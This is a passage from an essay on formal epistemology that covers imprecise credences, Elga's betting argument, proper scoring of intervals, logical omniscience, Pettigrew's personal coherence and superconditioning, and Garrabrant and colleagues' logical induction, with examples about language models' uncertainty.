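A reasoner with separate buying and selling prices can also turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers the model the survival bet for 0.45 and then the failure bet for 0.45. The model will pay at most 0.2 for survival and 0.4 for failure, so it refuses both. If it had accepted both, it would have paid 0.90 and been certain to receive 1.

Elga (2010) argues from a case like this in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* that perfectly rational people must have single-number credences. In his example, someone whose probability of rain is 0.1 to 0.8 is offered Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B.

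| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Expected gain as the credence in rain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | From +$12.50 to −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | From −$7.50 to +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 throughout |

The person knows that both offers are coming, learns nothing about the weather in between, and cares only about money. Elga thinks anyone rational will accept at least one bet, because accepting both guarantees $5 more than refusing both. People with single credences always accept at least one, since Bet A is attractive at any credence below 0.6 and Bet B at any credence above 0.4. But with an interval of 0.1 to 0.8, each bet seems optional when considered alone, so the person may refuse both.

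Elga considers several ways to forbid this. People could bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the interval, 0.45. But then a ticket paying $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to them, which restores the precision that intervals were supposed to avoid. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow their interval to 0.6–0.8, which would make Bet B attractive. But choosing to refuse a bet isn't evidence of rain, just as choosing to put on a raincoat isn't.

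Elga rejects the more natural suggestion that anyone who refuses Bet A should plan to accept Bet B. He gives the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If she has refused Bet A, her beliefs about rain and the payoffs of Bet B are the same as if nobody had ever offered her Bet A. Elga concludes that her earlier refusal can't make it irrational to refuse Bet B. He makes the same objection to judging the two refusals as a single sequence.

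However, Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, in separate work, pointed out that some rules for choosing with intervals do forbid refusing both bets if people look ahead. One such rule is to choose the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. Under this rule, a person who had accepted Bet A would also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while Bet A alone could have an expected gain as low as −$5. A person who had refused Bet A would also refuse Bet B, because its expected gain could be −$7.50, and would end up with nothing. Anyone who foresees this will accept both bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the rule escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

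Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele defend rules that permit refusing both bets but don't require it. The encyclopedia's entry adds that a lack of good decision rules wouldn't show that intervals misdescribe beliefs. People may be unable to rank two very different goods, which also leads to awkward sequences of choices, but we don't conclude that all goods must be comparable.

Elga's case shows that avoiding sure loss isn't enough to choose well. It doesn't show that intervals expose anyone to a sure loss, since a person who refuses both bets ends up no poorer. Looking ahead also works only if the person knows what is coming. A language model that is offered the two bets in separate conversations could still refuse both, though Elga's argument wouldn't apply to it, because he assumes that the person knows about both offers from the start.

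### Can a score reward honest intervals?

The Brier score gives forecasters with single credences no reason to misreport them, and we would like a score that does the same for intervals. A score is strictly proper if honest reporting always does better than any alternative. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no single-number score can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts.

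The difficulty appears when we try to score the model's interval of 0.2 to 0.6 for the firm's survival and compare it with a forecaster's single credence of 0.4.

| Rule for scoring 0.2 to 0.6 | Score if the firm survives | Score if it fails | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the midpoint | 0.36 | 0.16 | The interval does exactly as well as saying 0.4 |
| Average the scores of the two ends | 0.40 | 0.20 | Saying 0.4 does better in both cases |
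| Score whichever end is closer to the truth | 0.16 | 0.04 | The interval beats 0.4 in both cases, and 0 to 1 always gets a perfect score |

No cleverer rule can avoid all three problems. Suppose a rule gives the interval some score b, between 0 and 1, if the firm fails. A forecaster who says √b would get the same score, because the square of √b is b. If the interval also gets the same score as this forecaster when the firm survives, the rule can't distinguish it from a single credence. If it gets a worse score, nobody has a reason to report the interval. If it gets a better score, someone whose credence is √b should report the interval instead.

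Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler proposed a weaker property that scores for intervals can satisfy. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) developed strictly proper scores for sets of probabilities. Under its method, the person who will use the forecast announces how they will turn a set into a decision, and the choice among such methods is random. The impossibility result still holds, because it assumes one fixed score for each report and outcome, and this method drops that assumption.

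Calibration doesn't solve the problem either. We could call a model calibrated if between 20 and 60 per cent of the claims it assigns an interval of 0.2 to 0.6 turn out true, but a model that always assigns 0 to 1 would then be perfectly calibrated. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* cites a 2024 paper by Christian Fröhlich and Robert Williamson, which found that proper scoring and calibration agree for single probabilities but can disagree for imprecise ones. Anyone who scores a model's intervals therefore has to decide how much weight to give precision, because that can't be determined from the outcomes alone.

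### Intervals from language models

The simplest way to get an interval from a language model is to ask for one. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible probability of each possible answer to a question. If the lower ends added up to more than 1, the program asked again. This check would catch buying prices of 0.55 and 0.50 on opposite claims, but not the mismatch between 0.2–0.6 and 0.3–0.9. It therefore tests only partially for sure loss and does not test for coherence.

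In one experiment, GPT-5-mini had to work out a rule for transforming strings of letters from up to 80 examples. The researchers also made some output letters lower-case at random, which the model could not learn to predict from any number of examples. As the model saw more examples, the uncertainty calculated from its intervals fell along with its error rate, but the uncertainty calculated from a single stated confidence stayed too high. When the researchers instead increased the random changes, the interval measure barely moved, while the single-confidence measure rose. The interval measure therefore tracked what the model had yet to learn, while the single-confidence measure mostly tracked the randomness.

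The results on ordinary questions are less striking. Yang and colleagues measured how well each kind of uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Across three sets of unambiguous questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's intervals averaged 0.74 and its single stated confidence averaged 0.70. For GPT-5, both methods averaged about 0.80. Part of Gemini's improvement may come from having to consider several answers, because asking it for its four best guesses, each with a single probability, raised the average from 0.70 to 0.71.

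Yang and colleagues also compared the intervals with the answers the models chose. The choices best matched a rule of picking the answer whose interval has the highest lower end, which resembles the cautious rule that escapes Elga's argument. They acknowledge that they can't fully verify their assumption that a model's stated uncertainty is roughly rational.

Another approach calculates the intervals from several versions of a model. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) creates these versions by attaching different small sets of extra weights to one fixed model. Each version gives its own probabilities for the possible answers. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above every rival's highest. With 0.2–0.6 for survival and 0.4–0.8 for failure, it would return both answers. If the versions agreed exactly, it would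 choose the most probable answer, as usual.

By the envelope theorem, the lowest and highest probabilities across these versions are automatically coherent for the answers to a single question, provided that each version's probabilities add up to 1. There is no such guarantee across questions, because the same version could still give conflicting answers like the rain pair. Agreement between the versions is also weak evidence that they are right, since they share nearly all their weights and may share their mistakes. (Intervals in the literature on AI reliability sometimes have nothing to do with a model's beliefs. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), they express the evaluators' uncertainty about how often a model will fail.)

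Dragonevskiy proposes training language models to give separate buying and selling prices. A model could then show that it has no basis for a commitment by leaving a wide interval between them. To stop models from making every interval wide, the proposal adds a reward for precision and simulated bettors who punish precision that the evidence doesn't support. Dragonevskiy conjectures that the widths would come to match the model's real uncertainty. The results on scoring are a reason for caution, because a badly chosen reward could teach a model to report narrower intervals than it should.

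### The digit of pi

Intervals let a reasoner remain uncommitted on mathematical claims, but they help less with logical uncertainty than we might hope. If mathematical truths hold in every world on the list, "the 10^100th digit of pi is even" is either true in all of them or false in all of them.

| Answer for "the digit is even" | Avoids sure loss? | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.50 | No | No |
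| 0.4 to 0.6 | No | No |
| 0 to 1 | Yes | No |
| Exactly 1 if the digit is even, or exactly 0 if it is odd | Yes | Yes |

With an interval of 0.4 to 0.6, the model would lose 0.4 by selling the bet for 0.6 if the digit is even, or by buying it for 0.4 if the digit is odd. An interval avoids sure loss only if it includes the correct value, and the only interval we know includes it is 0 to 1. But this interval is incoherent, because coherence requires each price to lie between the smallest and largest amounts the bet could pay. If the bet pays 1 in every world, both prices must be 1. Natural extension would therefore replace the interval that expresses the model's ignorance with the correct value, even though nobody has calculated the digit. For "2^32 + 1 is prime", an interval of 0 to 0.6 would avoid sure loss, and natural extension would reduce it to exactly 0.

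If the list contains every world that propositional logic allows, any interval for either claim passes, just as any single credence would. Replacing single credences with intervals doesn't solve the problem of logical omniscience unless we also change the list of worlds.

The usual argument for intervals doesn't fit this case well, either. Elga explains that defenders of imprecise probabilities have unspecific evidence in mind, not limited computing power. If a stranger pulls toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, even unlimited computing power wouldn't give us a definite probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Enough computing power would settle whether the digit of pi is even or odd, and until then the evidence clearly supports a probability of about 0.5, because even and odd digits have been about equally common so far. Elga's example of thin evidence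 with a clear conclusion is whether the number of people born in 1984 was even.

An interval of 0 to 1 would also be costly. Suppose someone offered a bet at 0.30 that a remote digit is even, and did this for a hundred such digits. A model with a credence of 0.50 would buy all the bets and expect to gain 20, but a model with an interval of 0 to 1 would refuse them all.

Roger White's coin puzzle shows that this ignorance can spread to other beliefs. In the puzzle, someone who knows the digit writes the true word, "even" or "odd", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false word on the tails side, then hides which side is which. The coin is tossed and lands with "even" showing, so it landed heads if and only if the digit is even. A model with a credence of 0.50 in "even" keeps its credence of 0.50 in heads. A model with an interval of 0 to 1 for "even" has to widen its credence in heads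 from 0.50 to the interval 0 to 1. This widening, called dilation, would also have happened if "odd" had been showing.

James Joyce defends dilation by pointing to the individual credences in the set. Anyone who thinks the digit is probably even should treat the word "even" as evidence of heads, and anyone who thinks it is probably odd should treat it as evidence of tails. The interval widens because the set contains both opinions. But dilation can make a model prefer not to have information. Suppose the model can buy a bet on heads for 0.40. Before seeing the coin, it expects to gain 0.10. If it looks first and then chooses by the lowest expected gain, which is now −0.40, it will refuse the bet. It would therefore pay up to 0.10 not to look.

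Intervals make more sense for mathematical claims where the reasoner can't tell what its evidence supports. Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise credence, but that people with limited computing power needn't work out what it is. A model that has half-checked a long proof might reasonably give the theorem an interval of 0.7 to 0.95, then narrow it as it checks more steps. Yet if the list contains only worlds consistent with mathematics, that interval leads to a sure loss whether the theorem is true or false, because it contains neither 0 nor 1.

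## Counting only the worlds the reasoner has not ruled out

A reasoner can be unsure whether 2^32 + 1 is prime before doing the division and certain afterwards. To allow for this, a standard needs a list of worlds that shrinks as the reasoner works things out. In 1967, Hacking proposed giving each reasoner its own list.

### Personal possibility

Hacking kept the betting test and changed only which worlds it counts. He calls something personally possible for you if you don't know that it is false. A student who has never factored 2^32 + 1 has to allow for worlds where it is prime, so a bettor is guaranteed a profit from the student only by winning in those worlds too.

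Hacking refused to add any general rule about what a person must have ruled out. One seemingly harmless rule would be that anyone who knows A, and knows that A implies B, has ruled out B's being false. A long proof is a series of such steps, so someone who always followed this rule would know every consequence of what they knew. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, quote Hacking's fear that such rules lead "disastrously near the divine sense of knowledge".

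Garber developed the idea in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein then showed that his equations for gravity implied the shift, and this was good evidence for the equations. But he was already certain of the shift, and conditioning on something with credence 1 changes nothing. He had instead learned that the equations implied the shift.

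Garber therefore gives the reasoner a credence in "the equations imply the shift" and treats this as a simple sentence that may be true or false. Suppose a physicist is certain of the shift and gives 0.20 to the equations being right and implying it, 0.10 to their being right without implying it, 0.20 to their being wrong and implying it, and 0.50 to their being wrong without implying it. The physicist's credence in the equations is then 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Seeing the derivation rules out the two cases without the implication, so the credence rises to 0.20/0.40 = 0.50.

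Garber considered only the sentences that matter for the problem at hand, but he still required certainty about every truth of propositional logic that those sentences can express. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that some of these truths are far too complicated for certainty to be appropriate. Haim Gaifman, who in 2004 proposed a way to assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic, also limited the language in which a reasoner does logical work at any one time. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that restricting the language addresses the underlying problem. A child may know every word in "4,294,967,297 is prime" and still be unable to tell whether it is true.

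### The same theorems with different worlds

De Finetti's theorem and Predd and colleagues' accuracy theorem both hold for any list of worlds, so Pettigrew applies them unchanged to the reasoner's personally possible worlds, which are the ones it hasn't ruled out. A reasoner's credences are personally coherent if some set of weights on those worlds reproduces them.

Hacking holds that what is possible for you depends on what you know. Pettigrew counts a world as possible until you have excluded it by, for example, looking, remembering or calculating. On this view, excluding a world is different from giving it a credence of 0, a distinction that strict coherence needed but couldn't provide.

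Pettigrew's example has three claims, A, B and C, where C is the claim "A or B". At first the reasoner hasn't noticed any connection between them. The table shows how two discoveries restrict a reasoner whose credences in A and B are 0.30 and 0.40. Each world is written as the truth or falsity of A, B and C, in that order.

| What the reasoner has worked out | Worlds left | Permitted credence in C |
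|---|---|---|
| No connections | All eight | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| C means "A or B" | TTT, TFT, FTT, FFF | 0.40 to 0.70 |
| Also, A and B can't both be true | TFT, FTT, FFF | Exactly 0.70 |

While all eight worlds remain, any three credences pass. We can find suitable weights for the worlds by treating the claims as independent and multiplying. For example, with a credence of 0.20 in C, the world where A and B are true and C is false gets a weight of 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.096. After the first discovery, the credence in C must be at least the larger of the other two and at most their sum. After the second, it must equal their sum.

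The first discovery can turn a pair of bets into a Dutch book. Suppose the reasoner buys a bet on A for 0.30 and sells one on C for 0.20. It is down 0.10, and it gets that back only if A is true and C is false. Before the discovery, the reasoner had not ruled out such worlds, and the bets could have made 0.90. The discovery rules those worlds out, so the same bets now lose money in every world that remains.

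The ordinary laws of probability start to apply again one at a time, as the reasoner recognises the connections between its claims. A reasoner that had ruled out every logically impossible world, and no others, would again have to be coherent in the ordinary sense.

### Superconditioning

A reasoner can condition only on a claim it has a credence in, and the reasoner in the example had no credence in any claim that C means "A or B". Adding such a claim only postpones the problem, because the reasoner must then discover how the new claim is connected to the old ones. Pettigrew therefore allows learning to remove worlds directly, and uses a rule called superconditioning to determine how the credences should change.

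A plan for learning satisfies the rule if the same set of weights produces both the old credences and the planned new ones. The old credences must be weighted averages over all the worlds on the list, and the new ones must be weighted averages over the worlds that remain, with their weights scaled up to total 1.

Suppose the reasoner knows that C means "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. It is about to draw up a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true.

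| | Weight now | Weight if A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/12 | 0 |
| A only | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| B only | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither | 3/12 | 3/10 |
| **Credences in A, B and C** | 1/4, 2/3, 3/4 | 1/10, 3/5, 7/10 |

If the truth table shows that both are true, all three credences go to 1.

A reasoner might plan instead to keep its credence of 1/4 in A after learning that A and B aren't both true, and to lower B to 1/2 so that its credences still add up. Its credences would be coherent before and after, but a bettor could exploit the change. Today the reasoner sells a bet that pays 0.75 if C is true and another that pays 0.25 if A is true, and buys a bet that pays 0.75 if B is true. At its own prices, it collects 0.125 more than it pays. If A and B are both true, it then owes a net 0.25, for an overall loss of 0.125. If they aren't both true, the bettor sells the reasoner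 another bet, which pays 1 if A is true, at its new price of 0.25. The reasoner then loses 0.125 overall in each of the three remaining worlds.

In this example the old credences determine the weights, but often they don't, and then the rule helps much less. When the reasoner with credences of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.20 notices that C means "A or B", superconditioning lets its credence in C end up anywhere from 0 to 0.40, depending on how it had weighted the eight worlds. The rule prevents plans that are sure to lose, but it doesn't determine which of the conflicting opinions the reasoner should give up.

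### When failing to calculate is a fault

A reasoner that never does logic keeps all its worlds and so never breaks Pettigrew's rule, which seems to make laziness rational. Hacking anticipated this worry and answered it with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that you should never expect free information to make your decisions worse, and that you should expect it to make them better if it might change your choice. Calculation takes time and effort, so Pettigrew concludes that a reasoner should calculate when the expected gain outweighs them.

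Suppose someone offers the imaginary model a bet that costs 0.50 and pays 1 if 2^32 + 1 is prime. With its credence of 0.60, the model's expected gain from buying is 0.10. If it checked by division first, it would have a 0.60 chance of buying the bet and gaining 0.50, and a 0.40 chance of refusing it and gaining nothing. Its expected gain would then be 0.30, so checking adds 0.20. Even in the worst case, this takes only 6,542 divisions, one for each prime below 65,536, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The credence of 0.60 is personally coherent if the model has ruled out neither the worlds where the number is prime nor those where it isn't, but we can still criticise the model for betting without checking.

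Now suppose someone sells, for 0.40, the bet that the 10^100th digit of pi is even. At a credence of 0.50, buying immediately is worth 0.10 and finding out the digit first is worth 0.30, so the information is again worth 0.20. But every known method of finding the digit takes more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the model is right not to try.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy. By the model's own probabilities, its expected Brier score is 0.24 if it stays at 0.60 and 0 if it does the division. We would need some way to weigh accuracy against effort to say whether the improvement was worth it.

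On this account, the obligation to think depends on the thinker. A logic teacher who has derived a law a hundred times has no excuse for doubting it, but a student who has just learned about truth tables may have one. The account also gives a reason for Smithies's view that an ideal reasoner would know all of logic but might not know the weather. If thinking took no time or effort, a reasoner would never have a reason to leave a calculation undone, but learning the weather would still require observation.

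The weakness is that the reasoner's own credences determine what the calculation is worth. A model that was 0.999 sure that 2^32 + 1 is prime would value the check at only 0.0005, and a model with a credence of 1 would see no point in it at all. Both credences are personally coherent before the division, so the most overconfident reasoner has the least reason to check. Applying strict coherence to the same worlds would rule out the credence of 1 but not the 0.999. (When the credences leave the weights open, Pettigrew counts a calculation as obligatory only if it is worth its cost on every possible weighting, which excuses more reasoners still.)

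### The Riemann hypothesis at 0.90

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains that the conjecture puts a tight limit on the error of a formula that estimates how many primes there are below any given number. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step. The journalist Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the next day independent mathematicians announced they had verified it with several checking programs.

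Suppose a forecaster in November 2025 had a credence of 0.90 in the hypothesis and sold a bet on it at that price. The forecaster collected 0.90 and will have to pay 1. Since the hypothesis is true in every mathematically possible world, this loss of 0.10 was as inevitable as the loss on the rain pair. If we read plain coherence as covering mathematics, both are the same kind of fault by that standard.

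But a buyer would have needed a proof of the hypothesis to be sure of taking that 0.10, and in November 2025 nobody had one. The forecaster hadn't ruled out worlds where the hypothesis was false, and in those worlds the forecaster gained 0.90 from the sale. So the price was not a fault by Pettigrew's standard.

Another forecaster might give 0.90 to the hypothesis but only 0.80 to the limit on the error in counting primes, while knowing that mathematicians had proved the two equivalent. A bettor could sell this forecaster a bet on the hypothesis for 0.90, buy one on the limit from them for 0.80, and keep 0.10 whether or not the hypothesis was true. The bettor would need no mathematics that the forecaster lacked. Both forecasters lose 0.10, but only the second could have found the problem by comparing two of their own beliefs.

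Coherence alone does not make 0.90 a good forecast. A credence of 0.05 would have been just as coherent, even though computers had already checked the hypothesis in trillions of cases. To judge which forecast is better, we need the evidence or the eventual Brier scores, which are 0.01 for the 0.90 forecast and 0.9025 for the 0.05 forecast.

Somebody who sold the bet for 0.90 in December 2026 without having heard about the proof would also be personally coherent. But they would have a much worse excuse, because checking the news takes almost no effort. What counts as a good excuse will also change as AI systems improve, since a system that can help find such a proof can rule out worlds that a weaker one has to leave open.

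### Is the requirement empty?

Sinan Dogramaci objected in 2018 that any claim could be one that somebody hasn't ruled out. If so, a rule requiring certainty only about what holds in all your personally possible worlds may never require anything. Pettigrew replies that even if there is no claim everybody must be certain of, some people may still have to be certain of some claims. Someone who has just proved a formula must be certain of it, and can fail to be, because excluding worlds and setting credences are separate processes. For example, a language model could write out 641 × 6,700,417 = 4,294,967,297 in its reasoning and still give 0.60 as its final answer.

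Eells's more serious complaint about Hacking was that if a person's incoherence counts only when they are aware of it, then no incoherence is so obvious that they are required to notice it. The argument from Good's theorem partly answers this, because noticing an obvious conflict takes little effort. But on that argument, the person's failure is not making the effort, and there is nothing wrong with the conflicting beliefs themselves.

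Pettigrew also considers the worry that a claim might be true in all your remaining worlds without your realising it. He replies that this can't happen, because you would have had to exclude every world where the claim is false. Sudoku seems to be a counterexample. Someone who understands the rules and has read the printed clues seems to have excluded every grid that breaks a rule or contradicts a clue. In a proper puzzle, that leaves only one grid, so the solver ought to be certain of every square before starting. We could instead say that a grid is ruled out only once the solver has noticed what is wrong with that particular grid, but that would also excuse a solver who overlooked two 7s next to each other.

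Skipper and Bjerring show that any attempt to describe a reasoner's ability by restricting the worlds fails because of the problem Hacking feared. Even if we exclude only worlds that violate some trivially obvious step of logic, we end up excluding every world that breaks the laws of logic, because a world that contains a proof's premises but not its conclusion must violate one of the steps in between.

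Their own solution is to leave the worlds unrestricted and measure what a reasoner could infer in a given number of steps. Suppose its only rule is to infer X from "X and Y". Starting from "(A and B) and (A and B)", it reaches "A and B" in one step and A in two. A reasoner limited to one step can make either inference separately but can't reach A from the starting sentence, so the ability to take each obvious step no longer implies omniscience. If we count each division as a step, a reasoner that tries the primes in order can't find the factor 641 within 50 steps but can within 200.

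Pettigrew regards this work as complementary to superconditioning. The work describes how a reasoner arrives at a logical truth, and superconditioning determines how the reasoner should then update its credences. Someone still has to decide how many steps of reasoning, and which ones, to expect of a particular reasoner.

### What has a language model ruled out?

Abram Demski has proposed a precise standard, relative coherence, for one kind of AI system. The system includes a program that searches sets of sentences for contradictions and records what it finds. If the search has shown that "not A" is contradictory, the system must give A a credence of 1. If it has shown that A and B contradict each other, the system's credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of its credences in A and B. The bettor is supposed to be as ignorant of logic as the system.

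Demski observed that these rules take account only of contradictions involving one or two sentences, and left open whether they guarantee safety from sure loss. A simple case shows that they don't. Suppose the search has found only that "A", "B" and "A and B are not both true" can't all be true. A system that gave each sentence 0.90 would obey the rules, but it would pay 2.70 for three bets that together return at most 2. Pettigrew's version rules out these credences, because no set of weights on the remaining worlds gives all three sentences 0.90.

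Demski also points out that a bet on an open conjecture may never be settled. In the digit of pi example, if the model gave 0.30 to "even" and 0.30 to "odd", a bettor could buy both bets for 0.60 but would collect 1 only if somebody eventually found the digit. If bets pay only on settled claims, the bettor is sure to profit only if the prices add up to more than 1.

A language model by itself keeps no record of contradictions, and what it appears to know can depend on the question it is asked. Our imaginary model might immediately factor 4,294,967,297 when asked to, yet give 0.60 as the probability that 2^32 + 1, the same number, is prime. Whether it meets this standard therefore depends on what we take "ruled out" to mean.

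| A model has ruled out a world if | Rain pair, from separate conversations | 0.60 for "2^32 + 1 is prime" |
|---|---|---|
| It has refuted that world earlier in the same conversation | Passes | Passes, unless it did the division first |
| It would reject that world if somebody described it | Fails | Depends on the description |
| It could refute that world in 200 simple steps | Fails | Fails |

The first meaning is too generous, because a model could avoid every charge of incoherence by answering each question in a new conversation. The third treats work the model could have done as work it did, which belongs with the question of laziness. The second is closest to what we mean when we say a person has ruled something out. It catches the rain pair, since any competent model will agree that it can't both rain and not rain. But an examiner who uses it for mathematics has to report exactly which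 questions the model answered.

A model can also rule out the wrong worlds. If it makes a division error and concludes that 2^32 + 1 is prime, it has excluded every world where the number isn't prime, and personal coherence then requires it to be certain of a falsehood. Pettigrew suggests counting a world as excluded only if the process that excluded it is reliable, but reliable processes make mistakes too. For long chains of reasoning, it would be safer for the model to learn only that its proof looks correct, and to keep some worlds where the proof contains an error. It could then give the theorem a credence of 0.95 without being incoherent. Christensen's mathematician is also less than certain of a theorem, and so refuses to bet a house against a nickel on it.

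*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) judges a reasoner by whether a bettor with limited computing power could keep profiting from the reasoner's prices, which avoids having to decide what the reasoner has ruled out.

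## Protection against bettors with limited computing power

If only mathematically possible worlds count, a reasoner violates plain coherence whenever it is unsure of a mathematical truth. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, call this demand implausibly strong. Their own standard, logical induction, considers only bettors whose strategies a computer could work out fairly quickly. A reasoner fails this standard only if one of those bettors could keep profiting without limit.

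### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction treats a reasoner's credences as market prices. Each day the reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of some formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Anyone can buy or sell a share in a sentence at that price, and the share is worth 1 if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem-prover slowly publishes proofs. By day n, for example, it might have published every arithmetic proof of at most n characters.

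The bettors, or traders, are computer programs. Each day, a trader outputs an order specifying how much it will buy or sell at each set of prices the reasoner might post. The time it takes to compute this order can grow as any fixed polynomial in the day number n, such as n² or n³, but it can't double every day.

Traders hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted, so Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every world that obeys propositional logic and agrees with everything proved so far. Like a reasoner's personally possible worlds, these worlds become fewer over time, but here the theorem-prover rules them out. A trader exploits the reasoner if, across the worlds that remain at each time, the trader's net worth never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing power can exploit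 it.

Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the most the trader could have lost before then is 4.50, in worlds where the sentence is false. The proof rules out those worlds, so every share is worth 1 from day 10. The trader is 50 ahead by day 100 and 500 ahead by day 1,000, so it exploits the reasoner.

Traders can also profit from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in A at 0.20 and ten in B at 0.30, for a total of 5. If the theorem-prover then publishes "A or B", the twenty shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining world, even if nobody can ever prove A or B separately.

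A trader that wins a million and then stops winning does not count as exploiting the reasoner. In this respect the standard is much more lenient than de Finetti's, which a single sure loss violates. But it is stricter in another way, because the trader's gains don't have to be certain. They only have to be unlimited in some of the worlds not yet ruled out, while its losses are limited in all of them.

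### How one program can hold off every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion, whichever theorem-prover we connect it to. Setting the prices is difficult because traders react to them. For example, the sentence "My price today is below 0.50" is true at a price of 0.40, so traders should buy it, but false at 0.50, so they should sell. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be safe. The rules therefore require orders to change gradually as prices change. An order that goes from buying to selling must then pass through zero at some price, and the reasoner can post that price.

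The program lists every possible trader as a pair of a computer program and a time limit, and admits one more to the market each day. It runs each trader with budgets of 1, 2 and so on, and scales down any order that could make the trader lose more than its budget. Then it adds all the orders together to make one combined trader, giving the kth trader with a budget of b a weight of 1/2^(k+b).

Finally, the program searches for prices at which the combined trader's orders for day n could gain at most 1/2ⁿ in any world. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result about continuous functions, there are prices at which the combined trader buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0. Those trades can't make money, so suitable prices exist. The program tries one set of fractions after another until it gets close enough to them.

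The combined trader's total gains are therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If any single trader's winnings grew without limit, so would the combined trader's, because the others can only lose their budgets. The weighted budgets add up to 2, so the kth trader with a budget of b can never win more than 3 × 2^(k+b). That is 96 for the third trader with a budget of 2, but about 6.3 million for the twentieth with a budget of 1. Because this limit doubles with each place down the list, the reasoner could lose an enormous amount before its prices reflected a pattern that only a trader far down the list would notice.

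### What a logical inductor learns

To prove that logical inductors have a desirable property, Garrabrant and colleagues usually describe a trader that would exploit any reasoner without it. For example, suppose the price of a sentence kept moving between 0.40 and 0.60 forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 0.40 and sell it at 0.60, making unlimited profit while never risking more than 0.40. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price for every sentence must converge.

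The prices a logical inductor settles on are also coherent. If A implies B, then B can't end up cheaper than A, because a trader could otherwise profit by repeatedly buying B and selling A. *Market Logic I* points out that ordinary probability theory emerges only because traders can bet on every combination of sentences that "and", "or" and "not" can form, which means classical logic is built into the market from the start.

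Something like strict coherence also follows. Suppose a sentence's price keeps falling towards 0 even though the theorem-prover never refutes it. A trader can buy one share when the price drops below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. It spends at most 1 in total but collects more and more shares, each worth 1 in the worlds where the sentence is true. So the price of a sentence can approach 0 only if the theorem-prover eventually refutes it. A logical inductor can learn which sentences are contradictions as it goes along, whereas a strictly coherent reasoner has to know this before it sets any prices.

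These results concern the distant future, and a much simpler program could achieve some of them. For example, a program that priced every sentence at 0 and raised the price to 1 when a proof arrived would end up certain of every theorem. The more impressive results are about prices before the proofs arrive. Take the sentences "2^32 + 1 is prime", "2^96 + 1 is prime", "2^160 + 1 is prime" and so on, with the exponent increasing by 64 each time. They are all false, because 641 divides every one of these numbers. Suppose the theorem-prover takes far longer than n days to refute the nth sentence. A trader that didn't know about 641 could still sell a share in the nth sentence on day n if its price was above 0.05, wait for the refutation, and then look for another one to sell. It would never risk more than 0.95 and would gain at least 0.05 each time. So from some day onwards, the price of the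 nth sentence on day n must stay below 0.05, and the same argument works for any other threshold.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the position of the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had to verify the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proof. Once enough of them turned out to be right, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that were too hard to check.

A logical inductor also learns how claims are related before it can determine which of them are true. In one example, exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, but it is hard to tell which three. The seven prices will eventually add up to about 3 and stay close to that total, even as new discoveries change the individual prices.

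When traders can find no pattern in a series of claims, the prices approach the frequency with which such claims are true. Suppose the nth sentence says that the 10ⁿth decimal digit of pi is even, and no trader can tell in advance which of these digits are more likely to be even. If the reasoner kept pricing these sentences at 0.40, a trader could buy them and gain an average of about 0.10 on each. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 0.50. If the sentences instead said that the digit is a 7, the price would approach 0.10.

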